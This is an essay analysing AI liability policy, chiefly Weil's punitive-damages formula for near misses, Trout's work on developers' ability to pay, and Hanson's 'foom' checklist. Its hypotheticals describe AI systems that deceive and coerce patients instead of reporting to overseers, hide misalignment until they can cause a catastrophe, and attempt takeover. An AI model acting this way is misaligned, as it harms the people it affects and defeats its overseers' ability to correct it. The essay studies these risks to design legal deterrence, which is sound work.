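When a developer has little insurance, A depends on its own resources. Trout asked in 2025 whether each of the main companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, with revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between. They were losing money, and their survival would have depended on whether investors put in more money or tried to pull out.

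Those judgments soon became outdated. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. The company went public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It had already agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated, as S&P Global notes. A $20 billion liability would probably not bankrupt Anthropic today.

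Anthropic's market value now exceeds the $1 trillion harm in the example. Victims could not count on collecting that much, because most of a company's market value reflects investors' expectations of future profits rather than cash it holds. Anthropic's public offering came to about $81 billion, less than a twentieth of its market value, and a court could reach only the part of that money the company had received and not yet spent.

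The company's ability to pay a larger award depends on what its business is worth after the disaster, because that is when it would have to borrow, sell assets or issue new shares. Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion does $1 trillion of harm, and the disaster halves the value of its business to $875 billion. Investors will put in $1 trillion only if they get shares worth at least that much. But the whole company would be worth only $875 billion once it had passed their money on to the victims, so even giving the new investors every share would not be enough.

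A business built on AI models could lose much more than half its value, because customers might leave and governments might order it to shut the models down. Trout notes that the startups' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. The staff can leave for a competitor, since California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Data centers and chips are easier to sell, but lenders who hold them as collateral get paid first. If the disaster scared investors away from AI in general, rivals might be unable to buy anything.

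Courts usually can't make a company's owners pay its debts either. Trout thought Elon Musk's backing made xAI less likely to be judgment-proof. Musk could choose to rescue xAI, but a court could make him pay only in the unusual cases where the law holds shareholders liable for their company's debts.

Deterrence, however, depends on what shareholders can lose. A liability that bankrupts the company can cost them its full market value of $1.75 trillion, even if the victims recover only a fraction of that. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that loss costs them $1.75 billion on average, which is more than the $1 billion of expected harm in the example. So a very large developer may have enough at stake to take a $1 trillion risk seriously. It would still have far too little at stake for a harm of $16 trillion, and multiplying the award would not help, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares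 are worth.

Trout makes a related objection to Shavell's model, which counts only the assets an injurer has now and ignores future profits and anything else its managers care about. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and concludes that the race for market share probably distorts their decisions at least as much. A startup quickly spending its investors' money may worry more about falling behind its competitors than about a rare disaster, however much it would lose.

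## Weil's formula for charging catastrophic risk to smaller cases

Weil's main example is a clinical trial of a risky new drug. A company puts an AI system in charge of the trial, and the system can't recruit enough patients honestly. It lies to some patients and coerces others instead of reporting the problem to its overseers. The drug makes these patients ill, and they sue after finding out how the system recruited them.

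In the 2024 AXRP interview, Weil imagined perhaps a few hundred injured patients. A court can hear a case of that size and a large developer can pay the damages, so the injuries are, in Weil's phrase, "practically compensable."

The system in the example is misaligned, meaning it does things its makers did not intend. Perhaps it stopped at a drug trial only because its goals were narrow, it planned just a few months ahead, or it understood little about its own situation. A system with the same flaw and broader goals might have done far more damage. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but Weil doubts that it could have been sure the chance of a catastrophic failure was below one in a million.

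That makes the trial a near miss, meaning a compensable harm that arose in a way that could have led to a catastrophe no court could hear. Weil's other examples include a system that tries and fails to build a biological weapon, and one that is shut down after swindling people online to gather resources for a takeover.

The patients would receive punitive damages based on the expected cost of the catastrophe that did not happen. The developer would owe them even if nobody there had acted maliciously or recklessly. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute, Weil used compensatory damages for the risks that a developer can insure against.

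The formula for the award appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post Weil published in February 2024 alongside the full paper. In October 2026, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* called for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

### The terms of the formula

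Each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, S, is

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

Each pair of letters stands for a single quantity:

- N is the expected unlitigable harm. For one possible catastrophe, it is the chance of the catastrophe (r) times its cost (C), judged when the developer took the risky decision.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm from the developer's conduct.
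- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It is the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when the developer reduces that kind of injury by one per cent.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

N determines the amount to divide. For a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, Weil would charge the developer a millionth of the value of everyone's survival. Regulators value a life at $10 million, so 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and the charge would be $80 billion.

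If a system could cause several catastrophes, their expected costs are added together. In the AXRP interview, Weil's example also included a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. Those deaths would cost $10 trillion, so this risk adds $1 billion to N. The extinction risk is 100 times less likely but adds $80 billion, nearly all of the total. That figure leaves out future generations, and what N should include is disputed.

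The fraction CP/CT gives a plaintiff who suffered 1% of the compensable harm 1% of the punitive damages. EP/EA then raises or lowers that share according to how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the patients' expected injuries also halve the risk of extinction, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the risk of extinction by only 10%, the elasticity is 10% divided by 50%, or 0.2.

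The elasticity of an injury depends on which precaution the court has in mind. Suppose the developer could have filtered out misleading recruitment messages, which would have halved the patients' injuries without reducing the risk of extinction, or trained the system to be honest, which would have halved both. The elasticity is zero for the filter and 1 for the training. In a comment on his summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil wrote that the precautions that count are the most cost-effective ones. If the filter is much cheaper, the patients' injuries could have an elasticity near zero, even though they came from the same flaw that made the system dangerous. The court would also have to know what each precaution would have cost.

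### Dividing $80 billion between two groups of patients

Suppose the AI system injured 400 patients, each of whom lost $1 million. It deceived 100 of them into joining the trial and miscalculated the doses of the other 300, who had joined freely. An expert persuades the jury that the elasticity is 0.1 for the patients who got the wrong dose and 0.9 for the deceived patients, because a more honest system would also be much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

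The deceived patients suffered a quarter of the harm. Weighting each elasticity by the harm gives an average of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.3. The formula then divides the $80 billion like this:

| Patients | Compensable harm | Elasticity | Punitive damages for the group | Punitive damages per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deceived | $100 million | 0.9 | $60 billion | $600 million |
| 300 given the wrong dose | $300 million | 0.1 | $20 billion | about $67 million |

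Weil calls EA an average without saying what kind, and the choice changes how much the developer pays. A simple average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, which would give the deceived patients $36 billion and the others $12 billion, leaving $32 billion of the risk uncharged. If the deceived patients were the larger group, with $300 million of the harm, the simple average would make the developer pay $112 billion.

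Adding up every plaintiff's share shows why:

total award = N × [sum of (CP/CT) × EP] / EA.

The sum in brackets is the average elasticity weighted by harm. It cancels EA, leaving N, only if EA is that same weighted average.

The formula also depends only on the ratios between the elasticities. If they were 0.09 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the average would be 0.03 and every award would stay the same. If the system could cause only one kind of compensable harm, EP would equal EA and the elasticity would cancel out. The developer would then owe the full $80 billion even if preventing the patients' injuries would have done almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

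In the formula as written, elasticity determines who gets the money but not how much the developer pays in total. This doesn't seem to be what Weil wants. In his comment on cost-effective precautions, he wrote that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that those precautions would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and that the formula should "put heavy weight on the elasticity."

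At $600 million for each deceived patient, a successful suit would give the plaintiff an enormous windfall. Weil suggests that legislation could send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The developer would still pay the same amount, so its incentive would not change.

### The harm expected or the harm done

CT could mean either the compensable harm the developer should have expected in advance or the compensable harm its system went on to cause. The choice can change the award by hundreds of billions of dollars.

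Suppose a system can have only one kind of near miss, which would do $400 million of compensable harm. The near-miss probability, q, is the chance that the developer's conduct leads to such a near miss and that the plaintiffs sue and win. Suppose q is 10%.

If CT is the harm expected in advance, it equals 10% of $400 million, or $40 million. The plaintiffs who come to court have together lost $400 million, so CP/CT is 10 and the award is 10 times N. In general, if the developer has a chance q of having to pay, the award is N/q and the developer's expected payment is N.

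If CT is the harm the system did, it is $400 million and the fraction comes to one. The award is N, and the expected payment is only qN. With an N of $80 billion, the results are:

| | CT is the harm expected in advance | CT is the harm done |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $40 million | $400 million |
| Award after a near miss | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| Expected payment | $80 billion | $8 billion |

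N/q has the same form as the detection multiplier, H/p, with the expected catastrophe in place of the harm and the chance of a near miss in place of the chance of paying. The reasoning behind H/p may or may not also justify N/q.

Weil's post supports both meanings. He defines CT as the "total expected practically compensable harm," and his stated goal is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. An award of N/q achieves that goal. But he treats measuring CT as estimating "how much legally compensable harm the system has actually done," because the developer will withdraw the system after the near miss and there will be no more harm to count. In the drug-trial example, too, the developer pays N, which is a millionth of the value of human extinction. In the passage he quotes from the full paper, Weil explains when to judge N but doesn't mention CT.

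One of Weil's claims can help decide between these two readings of CT. He writes that a precaution that reduces CT without reducing N would not lower the developer's expected punitive damages, unless it prevented compensable harm altogether. Suppose the developer cuts q from 10% to 5% and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. If CT is the harm expected in advance, the award doubles to $1.6 trillion and the expected payment stays at $80 billion, as Weil says. If CT is the harm done, the award stays at $80 billion and the expected payment falls from $8 billion to $4 billion, which contradicts his claim.

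In Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 podcast interview, Weil gave an example that also requires an award of N/q. In it, a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the developer can insure at most $1 trillion. Weil said that near misses (which he also calls warning shots) would have to be ten times as likely as the catastrophe, which means a probability of at least 1%.

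In this example N is $10 billion. Dividing it by 1% gives $1 trillion, the most the developer can pay. If near misses were any rarer, N/q would exceed that limit and the developer would expect to pay less than N. An award of N alone would be $10 billion however rare near misses were, so it would never reach the limit.

Weil's condition follows from requiring the award to be no larger than the developer's ability to pay, A:

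rC/q ≤ A, and therefore q/r ≥ C/A.

So a near miss must be at least C/A times as likely as the catastrophe, where C is the cost of the catastrophe and A is the amount the developer can pay. For the one-in-a-million risk of extinction, C is $80 quadrillion. If A is $1 trillion, a near miss must be at least 80,000 times as likely as extinction, which means a probability of at least 8%.

If the developer had only $20 billion, Trout's figure for the most insurance any company holds, it couldn't pay an $80 billion award even if a near miss were certain. For the awards to total $80 billion, it would have to expect four near-miss cases, each with an award of $20 billion.

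The formula allows for this, because CT can cover more than one case. If a developer expects ten equal near misses, the harm in each is a tenth of CT and each award is $8 billion. With that many cases, the two meanings of CT give nearly the same result, since the harm done will usually be close to the harm expected. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, thought ten cases would be much better than one, partly because the errors of individual juries would average out. Weil agreed that a few would help, but said that in principle none has to happen, because a developer that expects to pay may take enough care to avoid every near miss.

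Weil's aims and most of his explanations favor using the harm expected in advance. That makes CT much harder to estimate than he suggests. A jury can add up the medical bills and other losses of 400 patients. To find the harm expected in advance, it would also have to decide how likely the trial was to go wrong and consider near misses of other kinds that never occurred.

Counting the harm done also has a problem, though a smaller one, because patients may not all sue at once. If the first jury believes there are 200 victims but there turn out to be 400, the first plaintiffs will get double their proper share.

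### Estimating N from tests of the system

Weil would estimate N with model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluators would first list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe, through either its own misalignment or someone's misuse. For each pathway, they would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system was capable of following it, and another to estimate the chance that it would do so if it could.

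For example, evaluators might find a 1% chance that the system was capable of a takeover that ends in extinction, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would attempt one if capable. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance, and so an N of $80 billion. Other pathways would add to this. Weil regards the total as a lower bound, since the evaluators will not have thought of every pathway.

It is a lower bound only if the individual estimates are not too high, and chances this small are very hard to measure. A system with a true takeover-attempt rate of 1 in 5,000 would still get through 10,000 realistic trials without an attempt about one time in seven. Its N would be $160 billion instead of $80 billion. Weil would also look at general warning signs, such as whether the system seeks power, resists being shut down, pursues long-term goals or colludes with other AI systems.

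In the Cognitive Revolution interview, host Nathan Labenz asked what the drug trial was a near miss for. Weil replied that it depended on the system's capabilities. The risk may have been small if the system could not have built a biological weapon or done anything comparable, but it may have been much larger if the system was highly capable and just happened to care only about a six-month study. In the AXRP interview, he acknowledged that a developer might avoid most of the award by showing it had good reason to be confident that the system's goals were narrow.

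A near miss makes it more likely that the system was badly misaligned all along, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will now probably recall and retrain it. Weil therefore estimates the risk as of the time the developer trained or deployed the system, based on what a reasonable person would have thought the risk was, given what the developer knew or should have known. Evaluators can use the near miss to choose which pathways to study, but not to adjust their probabilities.

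Weil put this a little more loosely in the AXRP interview, saying that a jury could update somewhat on how the system had failed. The two statements are compatible if the jury treats the failure only as evidence of what a careful developer would have discovered beforehand.

There may be no single correct N. Weil expects each side to call experts, and the jury to choose a figure from the range a reasonable person could have reached. He isn't very worried about inaccurate juries, since developers respond to the award they expect and random errors should cancel out.

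A jury's overestimates and underestimates cancel out only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award $40 billion or $120 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer that can pay at most $80 billion will pay either $40 billion or $80 billion, an average of $60 billion, because the larger award can't be collected in full.

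The evaluations that Weil describes would not supply the elasticities, which require an estimate of how a different precaution would have changed both the patients' injuries and the chance of a catastrophe. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout doubted that harms correlated with uninsurable risks would be easy to find, and thought that punitive damages for them would send developers a "very oblique and noisy signal." Weil accepts that the estimates would be difficult, but thinks a court is better placed than a regulator to make them, because it has to assess only one system and has already seen how that system failed.

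### Hanson's checklist

In *Foom Liability*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a way to set such awards without estimating N. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system finds a way to improve itself very rapidly. The system's values change as it grows, its owners notice nothing until it can resist them, and it then kills everyone.

Hanson was less worried about this than some people, and wanted a policy that would make sense whether the risk was high or low. He reasoned that so much has to go wrong in the foom scenario that near misses should be far more common. For instance, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but be unable to do much damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would also work to avoid the worst case.

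Under Hanson's formula, the total damages D are

D = (M + H) × Fᵏ.

H is the harm to the victims. M and F are fixed numbers that policymakers would choose, with M above zero and F above one. M ensures that a near miss costs something even if the victims lost very little. The exponent k (Hanson writes N, but it is unrelated to Weil's N) is the number of conditions on a list of eight that contributed to the harm:

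- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners were negligent in monitoring it;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property from people other than its owners.

The drug-trial system deceived people and acted as an agent, so k is at least two. Suppose k is 2, the patients' losses are $400 million, M is $100 million and F is 2. The developer then owes $500 million × 2², or $2 billion. Under Weil's formula, with CT as the harm done, it would owe $80.4 billion in compensatory and punitive damages. F would have to be about 12.7 to produce the same total.

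Hanson told Weil that the formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil rejected it, saying in the AXRP interview that it seemed arbitrary and that he saw no good reason to weight all eight conditions equally. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a court would have to decide how to treat a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving." The jury would therefore still have a lot of discretion, and the award would follow the risk only loosely.

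The drug trial supports the complaint about matters of degree. With F at 12.7, the damages would rise from about $80 billion to about $1 trillion if the jury made just one more finding, that the system could do a "wide" range of tasks.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out the related problem that the parties would fight over what counts as one incident. Suppose F is 10, and a system steals property in one city and deceives people in another. The court multiplies the damages by 100 if it treats this as a single incident, but by only 10 for each harm if it treats the theft and the deception as separate incidents.

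When another commenter asked what a near miss would look like in practice, a reply defined it as any harm that an AI system helped to cause, that the responsible party had a duty to avoid, and that involved at least one of the eight conditions. This definition is much broader than Weil's and would cover a self-driving car that hits someone while acting as an agent, even if the car's software could never have threatened anyone who wasn't near a road. But it would not cover an AI system that its developer catches trying to escape before anyone gets hurt. Weil's proposal would not cover that case either, because it needs an injured plaintiff.

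People who think foom is likely may expect few near misses. One commenter argued that, on this view, a sufficiently capable system would realize it was better off waiting until it was almost certain to succeed. Still, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Hanson called the "top foom doomer," wrote that he could see Hanson's scheme helping if it were in force worldwide.

Hanson's formula has the advantage of being predictable. Once lawmakers agreed on M and F, a developer could work out roughly what a given accident would cost it, and no jury would have to estimate the chance of human extinction. People who disagree about the risk would presumably disagree about F too, but they could settle the argument once instead of in every trial.

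Filan suggested combining the two approaches by designing a simple formula that approximates Weil's and leaves juries little discretion. Weil thought such a formula would be very valuable but that nobody yet knew how to design one. He also doubted that judges would impose it on their own. Unless a legislature wrote it into law, a jury could ignore an expert witness who recommended it.

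## Whether the detection argument still works for catastrophes

The detection multiplier and the catastrophe-based award share a principle. If an injurer won't pay for its harm in some outcomes, a court can charge it for that harm in the outcomes where it does pay. Both rules set

punitive damages = expected unpaid harm ÷ chance of a case in which the injurer pays.

The chemical plant's old tank has a 10% chance of leaking each year, and victims win a case after one leak in four. The plant therefore has a 2.5% chance each year of losing a case and a 7.5% chance of doing $1 million of harm without paying for it, so its expected unpaid harm is $75,000. Dividing $75,000 by 2.5% gives punitive damages of $3 million. The plant would also pay $1 million in compensatory damages, for a total of $4 million, which equals H/p.

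For an AI developer, the expected unpaid harm is N and the chance of a case is the near-miss probability, q. The catastrophe-based award, D, is therefore N/q, so the developer expects to pay q × N/q = N in punitive damages.

Suppose a system that runs drug trials has a 20% chance of a near miss that does $50 million of harm, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe that would leave no court to hear a claim. The expected harm from the catastrophe, N, is $1 billion, so the punitive award after a near miss, D, is $5 billion. The developer expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages and $10 million in compensatory damages. The total, $1.01 billion, equals the harm it expects to cause.

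The division by q is easy to leave out. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil gives the example of a system that cost 100 patients $100,000 each and had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil would award each patient $20 million in punitive damages, for a total of $2 billion. This total equals N, so it charges the developer for the whole risk only if a near-miss case was certain. If q were 20%, the developer would expect to pay $400 million, and the correct award would be $10 billion.

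On the deterrence view, both rules set the award by the chances the injurer faced when it made its decision, which is why the plant owes $4 million even for its only leak. The obvious objection that undetected leaks really happen, while the catastrophe did not, is therefore no reason on this view to treat the two rules differently.

A developer whose catastrophe would destroy the courts also seems to meet Polinsky and Shavell's condition for punitive damages, because it has a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm. Weil calls the award "entirely consistent with the core normative rationale" for punitive damages, which is that compensatory damages alone deter too little.

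The arithmetic supports Weil on the developer's total expected payment, but the developer's incentive to take a precaution depends on how much the precaution would reduce that total.

### Preventing near misses without preventing the catastrophe

Leaks that victims trace and leaks they don't come from the same tank. A double wall prevents both in the same proportion, so the plant's owner can't easily prevent only the leaks it would pay for. But a near miss and a catastrophe are different events, and a developer may find a way to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes.

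Suppose the developer of the drug-trial system can buy either of two precautions, each for $300 million:

- **Access controls** would keep the system away from the computers and laboratory equipment it would need to cause a catastrophe. They would halve r, the chance of the catastrophe, but patients would be just as likely to get hurt.
- **A message filter** would catch half of the incidents in which the system deceives patients. It would halve q and leave r unchanged.

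Only the access controls are worth their price, because they prevent $500 million of expected harm while the filter prevents $5 million.

What the developer buys depends on whether the court recomputes the award to reflect the precautions the developer took. If it does, the award falls to $2.5 billion after the access controls, because N has halved. After the filter, the award rises to $10 billion, because q has halved. If the award is always $5 billion, neither precaution changes it. These are the total costs in each case, including the $300 million:

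| Developer's choice | Cost to society | Cost to developer, award recomputed | Cost to developer, award fixed at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither precaution | $1,010 million | $1,010 million | $1,010 million |
| Access controls | $810 million | $810 million | $1,310 million |
| Message filter | $1,305 million | $1,305 million | $805 million |

The developer buys the access controls if the award is recomputed, because its costs then match society's, but it buys the filter if the award is fixed. The filter halves the punitive damages the developer expects to pay and leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged.

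The court has to recompute both N and q. If it recognizes that the access controls reduced N but uses the same q for every developer, it will correctly reward the access controls but also reward the filter. If it adjusts q but assumes that all systems of a certain size are equally dangerous, it will reward neither.

Recomputing q also means telling a jury that a developer owes twice as much because it prevented half of its accidents. Craswell described the same tax on improvement for undetected harm, but for catastrophes the sums are in the billions.

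Weil acknowledged the danger of a fixed award in the AXRP interview as a worry about "Goodharting," after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Developers might "iron out all the practically compensable cases" without reducing the catastrophic risk.

In his 2024 commentary, Weil wrote that the cheapest ways to prevent near misses might not reduce the catastrophic risk as much, though he saw no strong reason to expect this. Whether they do probably depends on why the near misses happen. If a system deceives patients because it is generally dishonest, training it to be honest may reduce both risks. But a developer under pressure to cut its legal costs quickly will also consider filters, human reviewers and restrictions on the products that lead to most lawsuits.

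A developer can lower q without preventing any harm, for example by deleting the system's logs, because q counts only the cases that plaintiffs bring and win. Recomputing the award would offset this if the court knew how many near misses went undiscovered, but finding that number is the original detection problem.

### The right size for a fixed award

If a court does not know enough to recompute the award for each developer, or a legislature prefers to announce a fixed sum in advance, the correct sum usually differs from N/q.

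Suppose a precaution lowers the near-miss probability by Δq and the expected unlitigable harm by ΔN. With a fixed award, the developer saves D × Δq in expected punitive damages. Society saves ΔN, apart from the harm of the near misses themselves, for which the developer already pays compensatory damages. The two savings are equal when

D = ΔN/Δq.

The elasticity is the percentage fall in the catastrophic risk divided by the percentage fall in the compensable harm. Every near miss in the example does the same $50 million of harm, so the compensable harm falls in proportion to q and

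elasticity = (ΔN/N) / (Δq/q).

Rearranging this gives ΔN/Δq = (N/q) × elasticity, and therefore

D = (N/q) × elasticity.

With an N of $1 billion and a q of 20%, a precaution that halves the chance of a near miss calls for these awards:

| Fall in catastrophic risk | Elasticity | Correct fixed award | Developer's expected punitive damages before the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5 | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
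| 50% | 1 | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | 0.2 | $1 billion | $200 million |
| None | 0 | $0 | $0 |

N/q is the correct fixed award only when the two risks fall by the same percentage. Craswell similarly found that the best fixed fine for undetected harm can be higher or lower than H/p.

An award that gives the developer the right incentive to take precautions may still give it the wrong incentive about whether to launch the system. At an elasticity of 0.2, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a catastrophic risk that costs society $1 billion, so it may launch a system whose risks outweigh its benefits. At an elasticity of 1.5, it expects to pay more than the risk costs society and may abandon a system worth having.

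The access controls don't change the chance of a near miss, so they don't change what the developer expects to pay under a fixed award. A fixed award therefore gives the developer no reason to buy them, however large it is. If most of the best safety measures are like this, a fixed award will fail to encourage most of the measures it is meant to encourage.

Weil's formula uses only the relative elasticity, EP/EA, which cancels out when a system can cause only one kind of near miss. The award in the example is then $5 billion whether the elasticity is 1, 0.2 or almost zero.

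That is correct for a recomputed award, which should make the developer's expected payment equal N however closely the near miss is linked to the catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil writes that measures reducing N would earn a reward even if they did not reduce the compensable harm. This is true of the access controls only if the court recomputes N.

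For a fixed award, the relative elasticity gives the wrong amount. If the true elasticity is 0.2, Weil's formula sets an award of $5 billion when the correct award is $1 billion, which gives the developer five times the correct incentive to prevent near misses.

Giving elasticity heavy weight, as Weil wants to, therefore fits a fixed award better than the recomputed award that his formula otherwise implies. A court that did both, recomputing N/q and then multiplying it by 0.2, would set the award too low. The access controls would save the developer only $100 million, so it would not spend $300 million on them.

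### Catastrophes with no near miss

If a type of catastrophe never produces a near miss, q is zero and there is no case in which to collect damages. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that if some uninsurable risks are unlikely to produce warning shots, "this indirect liability mechanism would not work to mitigate them." Developers would then have too little reason to reduce those risks, because compensatory damages could not be collected after the catastrophe either.

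The detection multiplier has the same weakness when an injurer has no chance of being caught. But a government can often raise p by testing groundwater or hiring inspectors. Better reporting of AI accidents could bring more near misses to court, but it doesn't help if no near miss occurs.

The worry matters in practice because the most dangerous systems may be the least likely to show warning signs. Weil notes in his commentary that the drug-trial system could have done much more harm if it had concealed its misalignment until it could pursue more ambitious goals.

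Weil's main reply is that no near miss has to happen, because the expectation of paying for one is enough to make developers careful.

This is a good answer to the objection that the policy needs a steady supply of injured plaintiffs. It doesn't help if near misses are unlikely for reasons unrelated to care, because a well-informed developer will know this. Suppose the court sets the award at $5 billion, assuming that q is 20%, but the developer believes that q is 2%. The developer then expects to pay $100 million, a tenth of N. Weil accepts in his commentary that such a developer may rationally take more risk than is good for society.

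His other reply, from the AXRP interview, is that a developer doesn't know exactly what kind of system it will get. The system it builds might never have a near miss, but a very similar one would. When the developer starts training, it has to consider all the systems it might end up with and has a reason to guard against the failures of each.

Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of ten systems. Seven are safe, two would deceive patients at the first opportunity, and one would behave perfectly until it could cause a catastrophe. If the developer launches whichever system it gets, it has a 20% chance of a near miss. The prospect of a damages award for a near miss gives the developer a reason to be careful, even though the system that waits would never lead to a lawsuit.

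But developers usually test a system before launching it. If the tests catch both impulsive systems and the developer launches only a system that passes, the chance of a near miss falls to zero. The patient system is then one of the eight that pass, where before testing it was one of ten. So routine testing could remove the near misses the award depends on and leave the catastrophic risk in place. Weil's reply is therefore strongest when the tests are poor, or when they catch patient systems as well as impulsive ones.

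Near misses may also be rare because of where a system operates. If a developer uses a system only inside the company, few outsiders are exposed to it, and an employee who notices something alarming may have no legal claim. The system could still be as dangerous as one that millions of people use.

Even if a near miss happens, a catastrophe may close the courts before the developer pays. Suppose a lawsuit takes five years, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI disaster, whoever causes it, will have closed the courts by then. The chance that a near miss happens and the developer pays for it falls from 20% to 18%. Raising the award from $5 billion to about $5.6 billion would correct for this, just as H/p corrects for a leak that victims may not trace.

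Delay also makes the award less of a threat. If the developer discounts future payments at 10% a year, paying $5 billion in five years costs it only about $3.1 billion in today's terms. Interest on the award could make up the difference, provided the developer survives, and expects to survive, long enough to pay.

The rule must also be in force before developers make their decisions. If judges developed it case by case, the first developer to face such an award would have acted without expecting one. Weil agrees that litigation may be too slow and favors legislation that announces the rule before the first case. In February 2026 he was still proposing punitive damages for uninsurable risks, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance, according to the listing for a talk scheduled that month (Harvard College, 2026).

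### Collecting the award

Moving the charge from the catastrophe to the near miss makes payment possible only if the developer can afford the award. It also owes compensatory damages for the near miss, so the condition is

N/q + compensatory damages ≤ A.

For the one-in-a-million extinction risk, N is $80 billion. If a near-miss case has a 50% chance of happening, D is $80 billion divided by 0.5, or $160 billion. The developer would also owe the patients $400 million in compensatory damages, so it needs to be able to pay $160.4 billion in total.

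In the AXRP interview, Weil described a catastrophe no court could hear. A company is considering a launch that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The company's expected profit is $50 billion, but the launch is a bad bet for the world because the extinction risk alone has an expected cost of $80 billion.

If the company could pay the whole award, its expected damages would be $80.2 billion and it would cancel the launch. If it could pay only $20 billion, its expected damages would be $10 billion, and it would go ahead with an expected gain of $40 billion. It would need to have more than $100 billion at stake before the threat of damages stopped it. (This ignores the fact that a successful launch would also give the company more money to lose.)

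A company as valuable as Anthropic might be able to pay $160 billion after a near miss by selling new shares, since most of its business may still be intact. It would have much more trouble raising the money after a catastrophe. This is an advantage of charging for the risk in near-miss cases, but it doesn't apply to a small company with a dangerous system.

Insurance may not do much to help developers pay punitive awards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, suggests that limiting or barring punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, and contrasts this with Weil's call to expand them. If insurers respond to larger punitive awards by excluding them or leaving the market, less insurance money will be available to pay the awards, and a developer's ability to pay would then depend on its own assets.

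Weil would let developers show how much insurance they can get. In the AXRP interview, he said that if a developer could buy a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages would cover harms up to $100 billion, and only larger harms would count toward punitive damages. Better insurance would therefore reduce N as well as raise A. But if N consists mainly of extinction risk, better insurance would barely reduce it, because the harm from extinction would far exceed what any policy could cover.

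When an award exceeds A, the developer pays too little, and its expected payment also stops rising with the risk it takes. Suppose two developers can each pay $1 trillion and each has a 50% chance of a near-miss case. If the first developer's system has a 1-in-160,000 chance of causing extinction, N is $500 billion and D is $1 trillion, about as much as it can pay. If the second developer's system has a 1-in-1,000 chance, D is $160 trillion, but the developer still loses only $1 trillion. Both expect to pay $500 billion, although the second is running 160 times the risk.

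The developer with the 1-in-1,000 risk gains nothing by halving that risk, since it would still owe far more than it has, but it would save $250 billion by halving the chance of a near miss. An award too large to collect acts as a fixed award equal to A, and it encourages message filters rather than access controls even if the court recomputes N and q perfectly.

The same thing can happen with smaller risks if near misses are rare enough. In the example where N is $1 billion, suppose the developer can pay $20 billion. Cutting q from 20% to 5% does not reduce its expected punitive damages, because the recomputed award rises from $5 billion to $20 billion. But if it cuts q from 5% to 1%, the award would have to rise to $100 billion, which the developer can't pay, so its expected payment falls from about $1 billion to $200 million. It would therefore be willing to spend up to about $800 million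 to suppress the last few near misses, even if this did nothing to make a catastrophe less likely.

Weil acknowledged the upper limit in the AXRP interview, saying that the award itself would be too big if a system had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The figures above suggest that the limit applies to much smaller risks too. The award for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction can exceed what most developers could pay, and no company could pay the award for a one-in-a-thousand risk.

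### Evidence about p and r

Harm that escapes the courts can still leave evidence. Suppose investigators test the ground under 1,000 old tanks and find 40 leaks, and court records show that victims won damages for 10 of them. The estimate of p is 25%, but with so few leaks the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, which puts the correct multiplier between about 2.5 and 7. Testing more tanks would narrow that range.

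Near misses leave similar evidence, so q resembles p in this respect. A court could count how often comparable systems had injured people and how often the victims sued. These counts would be less useful for AI than for tanks, because each new AI system may fail in ways that earlier ones did not.

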